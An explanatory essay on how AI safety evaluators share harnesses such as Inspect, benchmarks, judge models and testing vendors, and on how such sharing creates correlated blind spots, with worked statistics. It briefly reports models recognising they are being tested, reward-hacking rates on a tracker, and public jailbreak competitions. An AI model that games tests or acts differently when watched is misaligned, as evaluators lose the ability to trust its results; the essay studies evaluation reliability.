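# Evaluation monoculture: the risks and benefits of shared AI safety benchmarks and test tools

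## What AI evaluators share, and how concentrated the sharing is

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or how readily it will do so when someone asks it to or attacks it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models before release. Non-profit groups, commercial firms and government bodies also test these models. The government bodies include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The results help developers decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards.

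Few of these organisations build every part of a test themselves. They take tasks from public collections, run them on open-source software, use another AI model to mark the answers, and sometimes hire an outside firm for much of the work. Sharing saves effort and makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in a shared part affects everyone who relies on it. *Evaluation monoculture* is a state in which most evaluators depend on the same benchmarks, software, grading models or testing firms. Dependence on one supplier for any of these is enough, so the field could be a monoculture in its software and still have quite varied tests.

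### One evaluation from start to finish

An AI safety evaluation starts from a hazard list, the set of dangers that the evaluator has decided to look for. In December 2026, the testing firm Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. Its list has nine entries, four for catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five for general risks, such as security and bias. Evaluators don't test for dangers missing from their list. When several evaluators use the same list, they share its omissions. This creates a *correlated blind spot*, a danger that they all miss because their evaluations share a design, a component or an assumption.

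The evaluator then needs tasks. One task might include a practice server with a planted security flaw, an instruction to break in and explain the flaw, and a reference answer. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of such tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to compare AI systems. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition that includes sharing, in which a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as its common framework for comparing models.

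Copies of public test items end up in the text that developers use to train models. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can lead to *overfitting to a test*, meaning gains on a test that do not carry over to new items measuring the same thing. Developers can also overfit without any leak, by picking whichever version of a model scores best. One defence is a *hidden test set*, items that the evaluator keeps from developers so that they cannot train on them or tune models to them. Another is a *fresh replication*, a new test set that researchers build to the original's specification to check whether models score as well on it.

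The *harness* is the software that gives the model the test items, runs the model's actions and records the scores. In the example, it starts the practice server inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), passes on the instruction, executes each command the model issues and keeps a log. If the harness cuts off slow commands too early, every hacking benchmark that runs on it will understate what the model can do, and a second laboratory using the same harness will confirm the wrong result. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail at once.

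A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that let it act as an agent during the test, reading the output of one command before choosing the next. A poorly designed scaffold can make a capable model look harmless. An artificial-looking set-up may lead the model to recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and it may make the model behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

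Finally, evaluators have to grade the agent's work. A short script can check whether the agent retrieved a secret string from the server, but free text, such as the agent's explanation of the flaw, is harder to grade. For that, evaluators often use a *judge model*, an AI model that grades another model's answers. The harness combines the grades into a score, such as the share of servers the agent broke into. The people responsible for the release then consider the score, compare it with a threshold if they have set one, and decide what to do with the model.

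A developer can outsource much of this chain to a *testing vendor*, an outside firm that builds or runs evaluations for developers. Two laboratories with the same vendor may share items, environments and staff. Four laboratories used one such firm, Irregular. A later section describes its failures in 2026.

### Inspect and the organisations that run on it

Convergence is easiest to document in the harness. AISI released its own harness, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. The documentation, *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the input and one for the target, which is either the correct answer or guidance on grading. The solver turns the input into an answer. The simplest solver sends the prompt to the model and collects the output, while more elaborate ones add instructions, conduct a dialogue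 or supply a whole agent scaffold. Users can chain several solvers together. The scorer grades the final output by comparing text, calling a judge model or applying a custom rule.

An introductory example in the documentation adapts the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether a person can infer other people's false beliefs. Three solvers run in turn to prompt the model to reason step by step, collect its answer, and have it criticise that answer. A judge model then does the scoring, since the output is likely to be wordy. The code is under twenty lines long, and the user can switch from an OpenAI model to one from Anthropic, Google or Mistral by changing one argument in the command. Part of the harness's appeal is plainly that it includes so much. But an evaluator who adopts it for its sandboxes also gets a ready-made scaffold and grading routine, so evaluators who share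 one layer of tools can come to share others.

Several of the best-known outside testers use Inspect. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has built its own cloud platform on it, and a member of METR's technical staff told AISI that the software was "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Other government institutions also use Inspect, though AISI does not name them. In late 2024, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* reported a little over 50 contributors to the project, including other safety institutes and frontier laboratories (the developers of the most capable models). AISI's more recent count is above 240.

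Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, replaced its own evaluation framework with Inspect. According to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the group had already run tens of thousands of samples on its framework. After a three-month trial, it moved all new evaluations to Inspect, largely to avoid duplicating other people's work. It also encouraged others to switch, hoping that Inspect would become the field's default format for sharing tests.

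AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) requires outside authors to build every submission to the institute's autonomous-systems suite on Inspect. Scoring must be fully automatic. Authors should use Inspect's basic agent unless a custom scaffold would materially improve performance, and should use judge models only to match an answer against a reference answer, because models' numerical ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. Each submission must also carry a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AISI detect later whether the test has ended up in a training corpus. Authors write the test items, and the standard advises them to ask an expert in the field how a professional would do the task. The standard therefore makes the framework uniform and pushes agents and scoring toward uniformity, but leaves room for variety in what the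 tests measure.

Inspect Evals, a library built on top of the harness, holds ready-to-run versions of published benchmarks. AISI started it with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, and it grew from dozens of evaluations at its launch in November 2024 to more than 90 by September 2025 and more than 200 in AISI's later count. Arcadia Impact has managed the library under contract to AISI since January 2025, and still described itself as the maintainer in a funding appeal that autumn. The appeal lists AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND as users.

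It also shows how small the team behind a shared component can be. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund three full-time-equivalent staff and received enough for 1.2. Individual grant-makers then supplied the $50,000 it sought to fill the gap. In a testimonial for the appeal, a member of AISI's technical staff noted that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, on the copy in Inspect Evals. If AISI also runs that copy, agreement between the British and American results is weaker evidence than it would be if the two versions had been written separately. This is a practical concern, because Arcadia Impact reports that a new release of a Hugging Face software library stopped evaluations from working, and that such changes can also alter how a test behaves without anyone noticing.

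AISI names Inspect's users and counts its contributors, but does not estimate what fraction of safety evaluations run on it. A large developer could well contribute to the project while running most of its own tests on in-house software. Evaluators who share a harness can also run very different tests. Apollo Research, for example, moved its work to Inspect and kept writing its own evaluations.

### Shared safety tests and the Frontier Hazard Tracker

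Inspect Evals makes a number of tests available to everyone. Allaire's launch list includes Cybench and GDM CTF, a set from Google DeepMind. Both use the capture-the-flag format, in which an agent proves that it broke in by finding a hidden string. The list also includes GAIA, which measures the work of a general assistant, and SWE-bench, which measures software repair. These two are capability benchmarks with no particular link to danger, but safety testers run them to see how capable a model is. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests the safety of ordinary chat by grading models' answers to prompts from a dozen categories of hazard.

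The tracker whose hazard list appeared above, launched in December 2026, was a more ambitious attempt to bring results together. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to an iAfrica news report that draws on TechCrunch, and the tracker is meant to centralise independent evaluations. It opened with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, test new releases on them and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

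Shared benchmarks are a considerable help to readers who want to compare models. On the benchmark for reward hacking, which measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, published rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers couldn't make that comparison from the developers' separate reports unless the developers had all run the same test. But the rates for all 20 models in that table depend on the same 25 scenarios and on one firm's view of what counts as cheating. Coverage is also uneven. The chemical and biological benchmarks each have results for 54 models, and the newest reports include between eight and sixteen results per model.

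The tracker's benchmarks have a single author, but the attacks it uses come from thousands of people. Gray Swan collects them through public competitions, 19 since September 2024, in which participants try to make anonymous models misbehave. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 1,179 of them succeeded against at least one model. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, iAfrica reports. But it has also developed 12 other safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on the tracker's test of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent processes).

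The tracker could make evaluation more or less concentrated, depending on what it displaces. It adds a welcome second source to the developers' own reports. But if buyers and regulators cited it instead of several other outside testers, they would depend on a single organisation for the hazard list, the test items, the scoring and the publication. The tracker is too new to tell which will happen.

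### Fragmentation in launch announcements, concentration in older research

Developers' launch announcements show much less convergence than the case of Inspect would suggest. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the primary announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by eleven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and four Chinese developers. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. Only about one in seven appeared in the announcements of more than three developers.

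Some of the long tail may come from developers who promote their own tests. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then applied to its own model, ten of them from OpenAI. Developers also sometimes use the same benchmark to support different claims. They presented LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as a coding test in 53.7% of the announcements that featured it. In others, they listed it under reasoning, agent work or, in xAI's case, "cost-efficient intelligence".

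The headline figure is a share of benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to how often developers use each one. If eleven developers each reported one common test and five tests of their own, 55 of the 56 benchmarks (98%) would have a single user, yet every developer would use the remaining one. The real data show a milder version of this pattern, with a few widely used benchmarks among many rarely used ones. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, featured in 46.8% of the announcements, and 74.5% featured at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

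Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, had earlier found research communities drawing closer together. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets in them, and looked at 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and facial recognition, over the years 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for income inequality. If *n* is the number of datasets, xᵢ the number of times that papers used dataset *i*, and x̄ the average number of uses, then

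G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The coefficient is 0 when papers use all datasets equally often and approaches 1 when they all use the same one. Because small samples bias it downward, Koch and colleagues multiplied it by n/(n − 1).

By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset were used seven times and the other three once each. The formula gives 0.45 for this case, and the correction raises it to 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and there its size and even its direction depended on how they specified the statistical model. This limits how far the result can be applied to today's chat models and agents, which come from the language field.

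The two studies differ in what they cover and what they measure, so together they don't show that concentration up to 2020 gave way to fragmentation. One covers datasets in research papers, task by task, and the other covers the tests that companies advertise. If most tests on a list have one user and a few have many, the distribution is unequal, and a Gini coefficient would reflect that. Baack and colleagues do show that a reader who wants to compare two new models from their launch pages will often find too few tests in common.

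The finding is much weaker evidence about safety testing. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers usually report on safety, and none of their 231 benchmarks addresses safety, bias or potential harm. Developers choose the tests in an announcement to show a model at its best. They run a different set before release to decide whether the model is too dangerous, and those tests could be far more uniform than the advertised ones, or less uniform.

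### The layers without a count

The evidence so far indicates that harness use is concentrated, at least among government and non-profit testers, and that the benchmarks developers advertise are fragmented. For the other layers, there are only individual examples. Inspect's basic agent is the default scaffold in one of AISI's suites, but the suite's standard requires authors to replace it where something else would work materially better, and does not record how many do. Inspect makes it equally easy to use a judge model and to switch to a different one, so Inspect's spread does not show whether evaluators rely on the same few judges. Irregular and Gray Swan are examples of how one vendor can serve or rank many developers, but they do not establish what share of all outside testing the two firms carry out. Hazard lists are perhaps the hardest case, since two organisations can arrive at similar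 lists by copying or because they face the same dangers.

To count these layers, researchers would need a record of each pre-release safety test that lists the source of the items, the harness and its version, the scaffold, the judge model and the vendor. Launch announcements do not provide this. With such records, researchers could apply the method of Koch and colleagues directly, counting judge models or vendors instead of datasets. They would still miss dependence that the recorded names don't reveal. CAISI's Cybench, for example, descends from the copy in Inspect Evals, and an auditor would have to trace the code to find links like this.

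## What common benchmarks and tools save, and what they make comparable

A model's benchmark score can change with the prompt, the scaffold, the computing environment or the scoring rule. Evaluators who use the same set-up can therefore be more confident that a difference between two models' scores comes from the models themselves. This is probably the best reason to share benchmarks and tools. Sharing also saves money and labour, and it allows larger tests than most evaluators could afford alone.

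### How test settings move scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compared how four software libraries administer GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The libraries word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's word choices are, range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI notes that these differences were not statistically significant with so few questions, and that scores varied about as much when it reran a single implementation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless presents the range as an effect of the settings.

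The evidence on scaffolds is stronger. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The choice of host can matter even more for models that several companies host. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which Epoch AI counted as failures.

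Even the memory limit on a test machine can affect a model's benchmark score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Raising it further let the agent succeed with methods that needed more memory than the strict limit allowed. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

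### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A much larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

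The difference in reasoning effort explains very little of the gap between the two headline scores. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 98.6% on the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. Readers soon confused the two. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, including in TNW's own coverage. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so about 37 of the 92 points of apparent progress came from the switch of harness.

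OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommend that evaluators test models with the settings OpenAI uses in its own products.

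OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its point matters for safety testing, where a harness that hides ability can make a dangerous model look harmless. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. It also warns that tailoring the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the test. A common harness is therefore good for comparison, but evaluators who want to know the most a model can do need to try others as well.

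### Why safety scores from different harnesses are hard to compare

Suppose one laboratory reports harmful answers to 2% of its test prompts and another reports 5% for a different model. The gap could come from the models, the test harnesses or chance, and nobody can tell which from the two figures alone. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this problem for attack success rates, the share of attacks that evaluators judge to have made a model misbehave. Each rate estimates an underlying probability that depends on the kinds of request, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are themselves comparable and each test measures its own probability well. Otherwise the comparison is like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year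 survival on the old one.

Differences in the number of attempts show how large the distortion can be. Some evaluators try each attack once, while others sample many responses and count the worst. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The first laboratory would report 1% and the second 39%, for the same model and the same attack.

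*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how set-ups affect safety scores by running six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and analysing 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than 2 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and passes them to separate calls to the model. It lowered the score by 7.3 points. Many of the parts had lost the answer options from the original multiple-choice question.

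In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points higher in open-ended form. The top model also changed, from GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice version to Claude Opus 4.6 on the open-ended one. A judge model marked the open-ended answers and a script marked the others, so part of the gap may come from the marking. But two laboratories could easily differ in both question format and marking method.

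Evaluators probably can't convert scores from one harness to another with a fixed correction. In Gringras's results, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same sycophancy questions. To compare two models properly, evaluators have to run both on the same set-up.

Such comparisons used to be scarce for agents. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks through a common harness. They found that earlier researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. Even with a common harness, the ranking could depend on the scaffold. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another, so making either scaffold the standard would have favoured one developer.

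### Apollo Research's reasons for giving up its own framework

Before it switched to Inspect, Apollo Research weighed four arguments for the move and four against. It expected to avoid duplicated work and to exchange tests more easily, because rewriting its own tests for partners' frameworks had been painful. A common tool would let teams compare code and discuss methods in the same terms. Apollo Research also wanted to support open-source tools in general.

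However, if Apollo Research adopted Inspect, it would lose control over basic design decisions, have to accept the complexity of a tool built for everyone, and wait longer for new features. Converting existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs. The three-month trial eased most of these worries. Inspect could handle the group's existing work, and Apollo Research expected Inspect to gain features that would have taken months to build in-house. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours.

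All four objections concern Apollo Research's own control and convenience. None is that a fault in Inspect could mislead Apollo Research and AISI at the same time. An organisation has little reason to weigh this risk when it picks a tool, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders who rely on evaluators to check one another. The benefits to each user, however, grow as more evaluators adopt the tool. The field could therefore end up with less variety than it needs even if every evaluator chooses sensibly.

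### Costs paid once and costs paid for every model

The cost of building a benchmark varies widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, at $566,296. This rough outside estimate is based on typical wages and the time experts would have spent reviewing tasks, and is probably too low. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) reports spending $1,224 on model calls for 150 test items on harmful behaviour by coding agents. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a pipeline that generated a safety test for models that handle images and text in one week, for $1.34 in fees. The last two figures exclude the researchers' time, and a low cost doesn't show that the items measure the right thing.

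Each evaluator also has to get the benchmark running. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that installing one agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built their common harness and hours afterwards. AISI says much of the infrastructure around evaluations is "developed from scratch by every team" that attempts serious work.

Evaluators pay the remaining costs again for every model. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, a little under $2 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses data from their leaderboard to put the median cost at roughly $800 for testing one agent on eight of its benchmarks. *ORBIT* (2026), which covers safety tests of several agents working together, reports an average cost of $40.76 for 50 samples of one coding task. Harder tests cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates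 a cost of $9,500 to test one agent on PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce 20 research papers. Astra's run at maximum effort on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098.

Most of those prices are for a single run. Hugging Face calculates that repeating every test in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, to measure reliability, would raise its cost to about $320,000. Good human ratings also cost tens of dollars per response, according to a 2024 IEEE Spectrum article by members of MLCommons. At $20 each, grading 12,000 responses from one model would cost $240,000, and the next model would need a new round of grading.

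How much sharing saves depends on whether building a test or running it costs more. Let *B* be the cost of building a test, *R* the cost of running it on one model, *E* the number of evaluators and *M* the number of models. If each evaluator builds a test and runs it on every model, the total cost is E(B + MR). If they share one test but run it separately, the total is B + EMR. If they also share the results, it is B + MR. The table gives totals for five evaluators and 20 models at an assumed $1,000 per run, first for a test that is expensive to build and then for a cheap one.

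| Cost of building the test | Separate tests and runs | One test, separate runs | One test, shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,600,000 | $600,000 | $520,000 |
| $1,200 | $106,000 | $101,200 | $21,200 |

Sharing the expensive test gives evaluators nearly all of the saving, and they can still afford to run it separately to check one another's results. Sharing the cheap test saves less than 5%, because almost all the money goes on the runs. Evaluators could save more by sharing the runs too, but they would lose that check. Building tests cheaply and automatically would therefore weaken the financial case for a single common test, provided the tests are good.

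Hugging Face argues for sharing results because a laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run overlapping tests and then publish only a single accuracy figure that nobody else can build on. It proposes publishing the full record of each run in a common format, so that the next group can spend its budget on new questions. Readers could also check the scoring without paying for another run, though they would not discover a fault in the test harness that left no trace in the record.

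### What a larger pooled test measures better

Pooling can also buy precision. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of some large population of prompts, and that an evaluator draws *n* of these at random. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a test with 200 prompts estimates that rate with a standard error of about 0.70 percentage points, compared with about 0.09 for 12,000 prompts. The smaller test would produce two harmful answers on average, with a 13% chance of producing none. It would also be poor at distinguishing this model from one with a 2% rate, because with 200 prompts per model the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, which is larger than the one-point difference. With 12,000 prompts per model, the standard error is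 0.16 points, small enough to show the difference clearly. Sixty evaluators with 200 prompts each could reach 12,000 by pooling them, provided that the prompts were not near-copies of one another.

Adding prompts to a test does not help it detect dangers it doesn't cover. MLCommons' first safety benchmark, a trial version from April 2024, assumed an English-speaking user in Western Europe or North America. More prompts of that kind would not have shown how a model answers in Hindi.

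To see the size of the problem, suppose that 5% of real use falls outside the test and that 20% of the answers there are harmful. The overall rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

Both tests still measure the 1%, so their results are on average 0.95 points too low. The typical total error combines this gap with the sampling error. It is √(0.95² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.18 points for 200 prompts and 0.95 points for 12,000, so using sixty times as many prompts reduces it by only a fifth.

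The larger test can even be more misleading. If its result were exactly 1%, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2% and exclude the true overall rate. The small test's interval would extend to about 2.4% and include the true rate.

### Whether common measures drive improvement

In IEEE Spectrum, members of MLCommons also claim that AI systems will become safer over time if evaluators measure them against common safety objectives. Their evidence comes from the consortium's speed benchmarks. Since 2018, the systems in these tests have become more than 50 times faster at training AI models. Results on the first such benchmark for large language models improved nearly threefold within five months of its release in 2023.

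These gains are impressive, but they only weakly support the claim about safety. Chip makers had strong commercial reasons to speed up training anyway, and the article does not estimate how much slower progress would have been without the benchmarks. Training time is also what buyers care about, whereas a safety score is a proxy for behaviour across countless situations. The article acknowledges that no single safety metric suits every use and that models can overfit to a benchmark.

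The ARC-AGI-3 episode shows that a poor public score can prompt a developer to investigate, but OpenAI then changed the test settings and left the model as it was. There would be better evidence for MLCommons' claim if models gave fewer harmful answers on fresh tests of a hazard after a common benchmark for it appeared, preferably with no similar fall for hazards that had no benchmark. The article came out with the trial version, too early for any such result.

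### Whether shared tools get repaired sooner

Another argument for common tools is that more users will find more faults. Kapoor and colleagues offer some support for this, having fixed many bugs in LiteLLM, a shared library that lets one program call models from different developers, while building their harness. For instance, the library did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning feature. Evaluators who write their own code also make mistakes, and often have nobody else to catch them. Gringras found an error in his scoring code that had created a false gap of 48 points.

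Wide use does not guarantee that anyone will check a tool for faults. The official code for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, came with a scaffold whose worked examples included test items. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for their runs, when they searched the logs with an AI tool, and they had to discard the results. Cases like these do not show that shared tools get repaired sooner than private ones. Researchers would need discovery times for both to show that, and organisations have little reason to publish faults in their private software.

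Anthropic noticed the effect of memory limits because its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers ran the same tasks in a sandbox that allowed programs to exceed their memory allocation briefly, while Anthropic's system killed any program that did so. Sharing the tasks but not the infrastructure helped reveal the problem. If both groups had used the strict sandbox, their scores might have matched, and Anthropic's only sign of a problem would have been its high crash rate.

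## Why tests that share a design miss the same dangers

A second test helps only when it catches something the first one missed, so its value depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. A simple probability model shows how much this matters.

### A model of shared misses

Imagine a complete list of the serious dangers in a new AI system, and *k* tests that look for them. The evaluators catch a danger if at least one test finds it. With probability *c*, a danger picked at random from the list lies where none of the tests looks, perhaps because all the evaluators use a hazard list that omits it. Otherwise, each test misses it with probability *r*, independently of the others. A single test therefore misses a danger with probability

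q = c + (1 − c)r,

and all *k* tests miss it with probability

c + (1 − c)rᵏ.

Adding more tests of this kind shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change *c*, so the tests will miss a share *c* of the dangers however many the evaluators add.

Suppose each test misses 30% of dangers. If *c* is zero, three tests together miss 2.7% of them (0.3³). The table keeps each test's miss rate at 30% and varies how much of it the tests share.

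| *c* | Part of each test's misses common to all tests | Joint miss rate, three tests | Joint miss rate, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.03 | 10% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 0.09 | 30% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| 0.30 | all | 30% | 30% |

A 10% overlap among three tests nearly doubles the chance that they all miss the same danger. With a 50% overlap, adding seven more tests lowers that chance by only half a percentage point.

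The evaluators could not discover this from their own results. Suppose a system has 1,000 dangers and *c* is 0.15. Each of three tests finds 700 dangers, and together they find about 845. If the evaluators assume those 845 are all the dangers, they will estimate that each test misses 17%. The misses they can see overlap no more than chance would predict, so they will conclude that the three tests together miss about 0.5%, when the true figure is 15.5%. They would need other evidence, such as an incident after release or a different kind of test, to learn about the 150 dangers that none of the three tests can find.

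### One better test or three ordinary ones

Suppose now that the money for the three tests could instead pay for one larger test that misses 10% of dangers. Three independent tests would be much better than that, but their advantage shrinks as *c* rises. If each still misses 30%, then r = (0.3 − c)/(1 − c), and the joint miss rate is

c + (0.3 − c)³/(1 − c)².

This reaches 10% when *c* is about 0.089, or about 30% of each small test's misses. Above that level, the single larger test catches more, so pooling can be the right choice when separate tests would miss many of the same dangers anyway. Pooling also avoids some false alarms. If three independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of safe systems, about 14% of safe systems will get at least one flag.

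The larger test's 10% miss rate, however, has to include its own blind spots. If its designers reuse the small tests' hazard list and *c* is 0.089, the larger test misses 8.9% of dangers before anyone runs it. To stay within 10%, it could miss only about 1.2% of the remaining dangers, whereas each small test misses 23% of them. Few tests could improve that much by being bigger. Pooling is much more likely to help if the designers spend the money on looking for dangers in new places.

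*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) draws a similar distinction for models trained on a single dataset. Some errors come from randomness in training, and retraining gives another chance to avoid them. Others come from gaps in the data. If the data include nobody from a rare group of qualified applicants, every model trained on that data may reject the same qualified person.

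The same arithmetic applies to evaluators who choose what to test by studying past incidents. Suppose one incident in 100 involves a certain hazard. If five evaluators all study the same 100 incidents, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them sees an example of it. If each studies a different 100, the chance falls to 0.7%. It is also 0.7% if they pool those records and all study the same 500 incidents. Sharing evidence does no harm here as long as the evaluators keep collecting it from separate places.

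### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical systems safer through N-version programming. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Engineers expected this to improve reliability because they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

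Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate authorship does not guarantee this. For each input, let θ be the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Later work calls this the input's difficulty. If two programmers chosen at random work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

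E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input that can occur is equally difficult. The programs therefore fail together more often than independent ones would, even if the programmers never communicate.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But the probability that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 it would be if the results were independent.

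The shared-miss model is an extreme case, in which θ is 1 in the blind spot and *r* everywhere else. When *c* is 0.15 and each test misses 30% of dangers, two independent tests would both miss 9%. The variance of θ raises that by 8.6 percentage points, to 17.6%.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they tried plausible distributions. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently, five versions would have brought the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs were harder than others, it took 17. They also showed that adding versions can make a majority vote worse if some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail. Safety evaluators can avoid that particular problem by acting on any danger that even one test finds.

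In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work among themselves, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

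Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The experiment's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, a tenth as many. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

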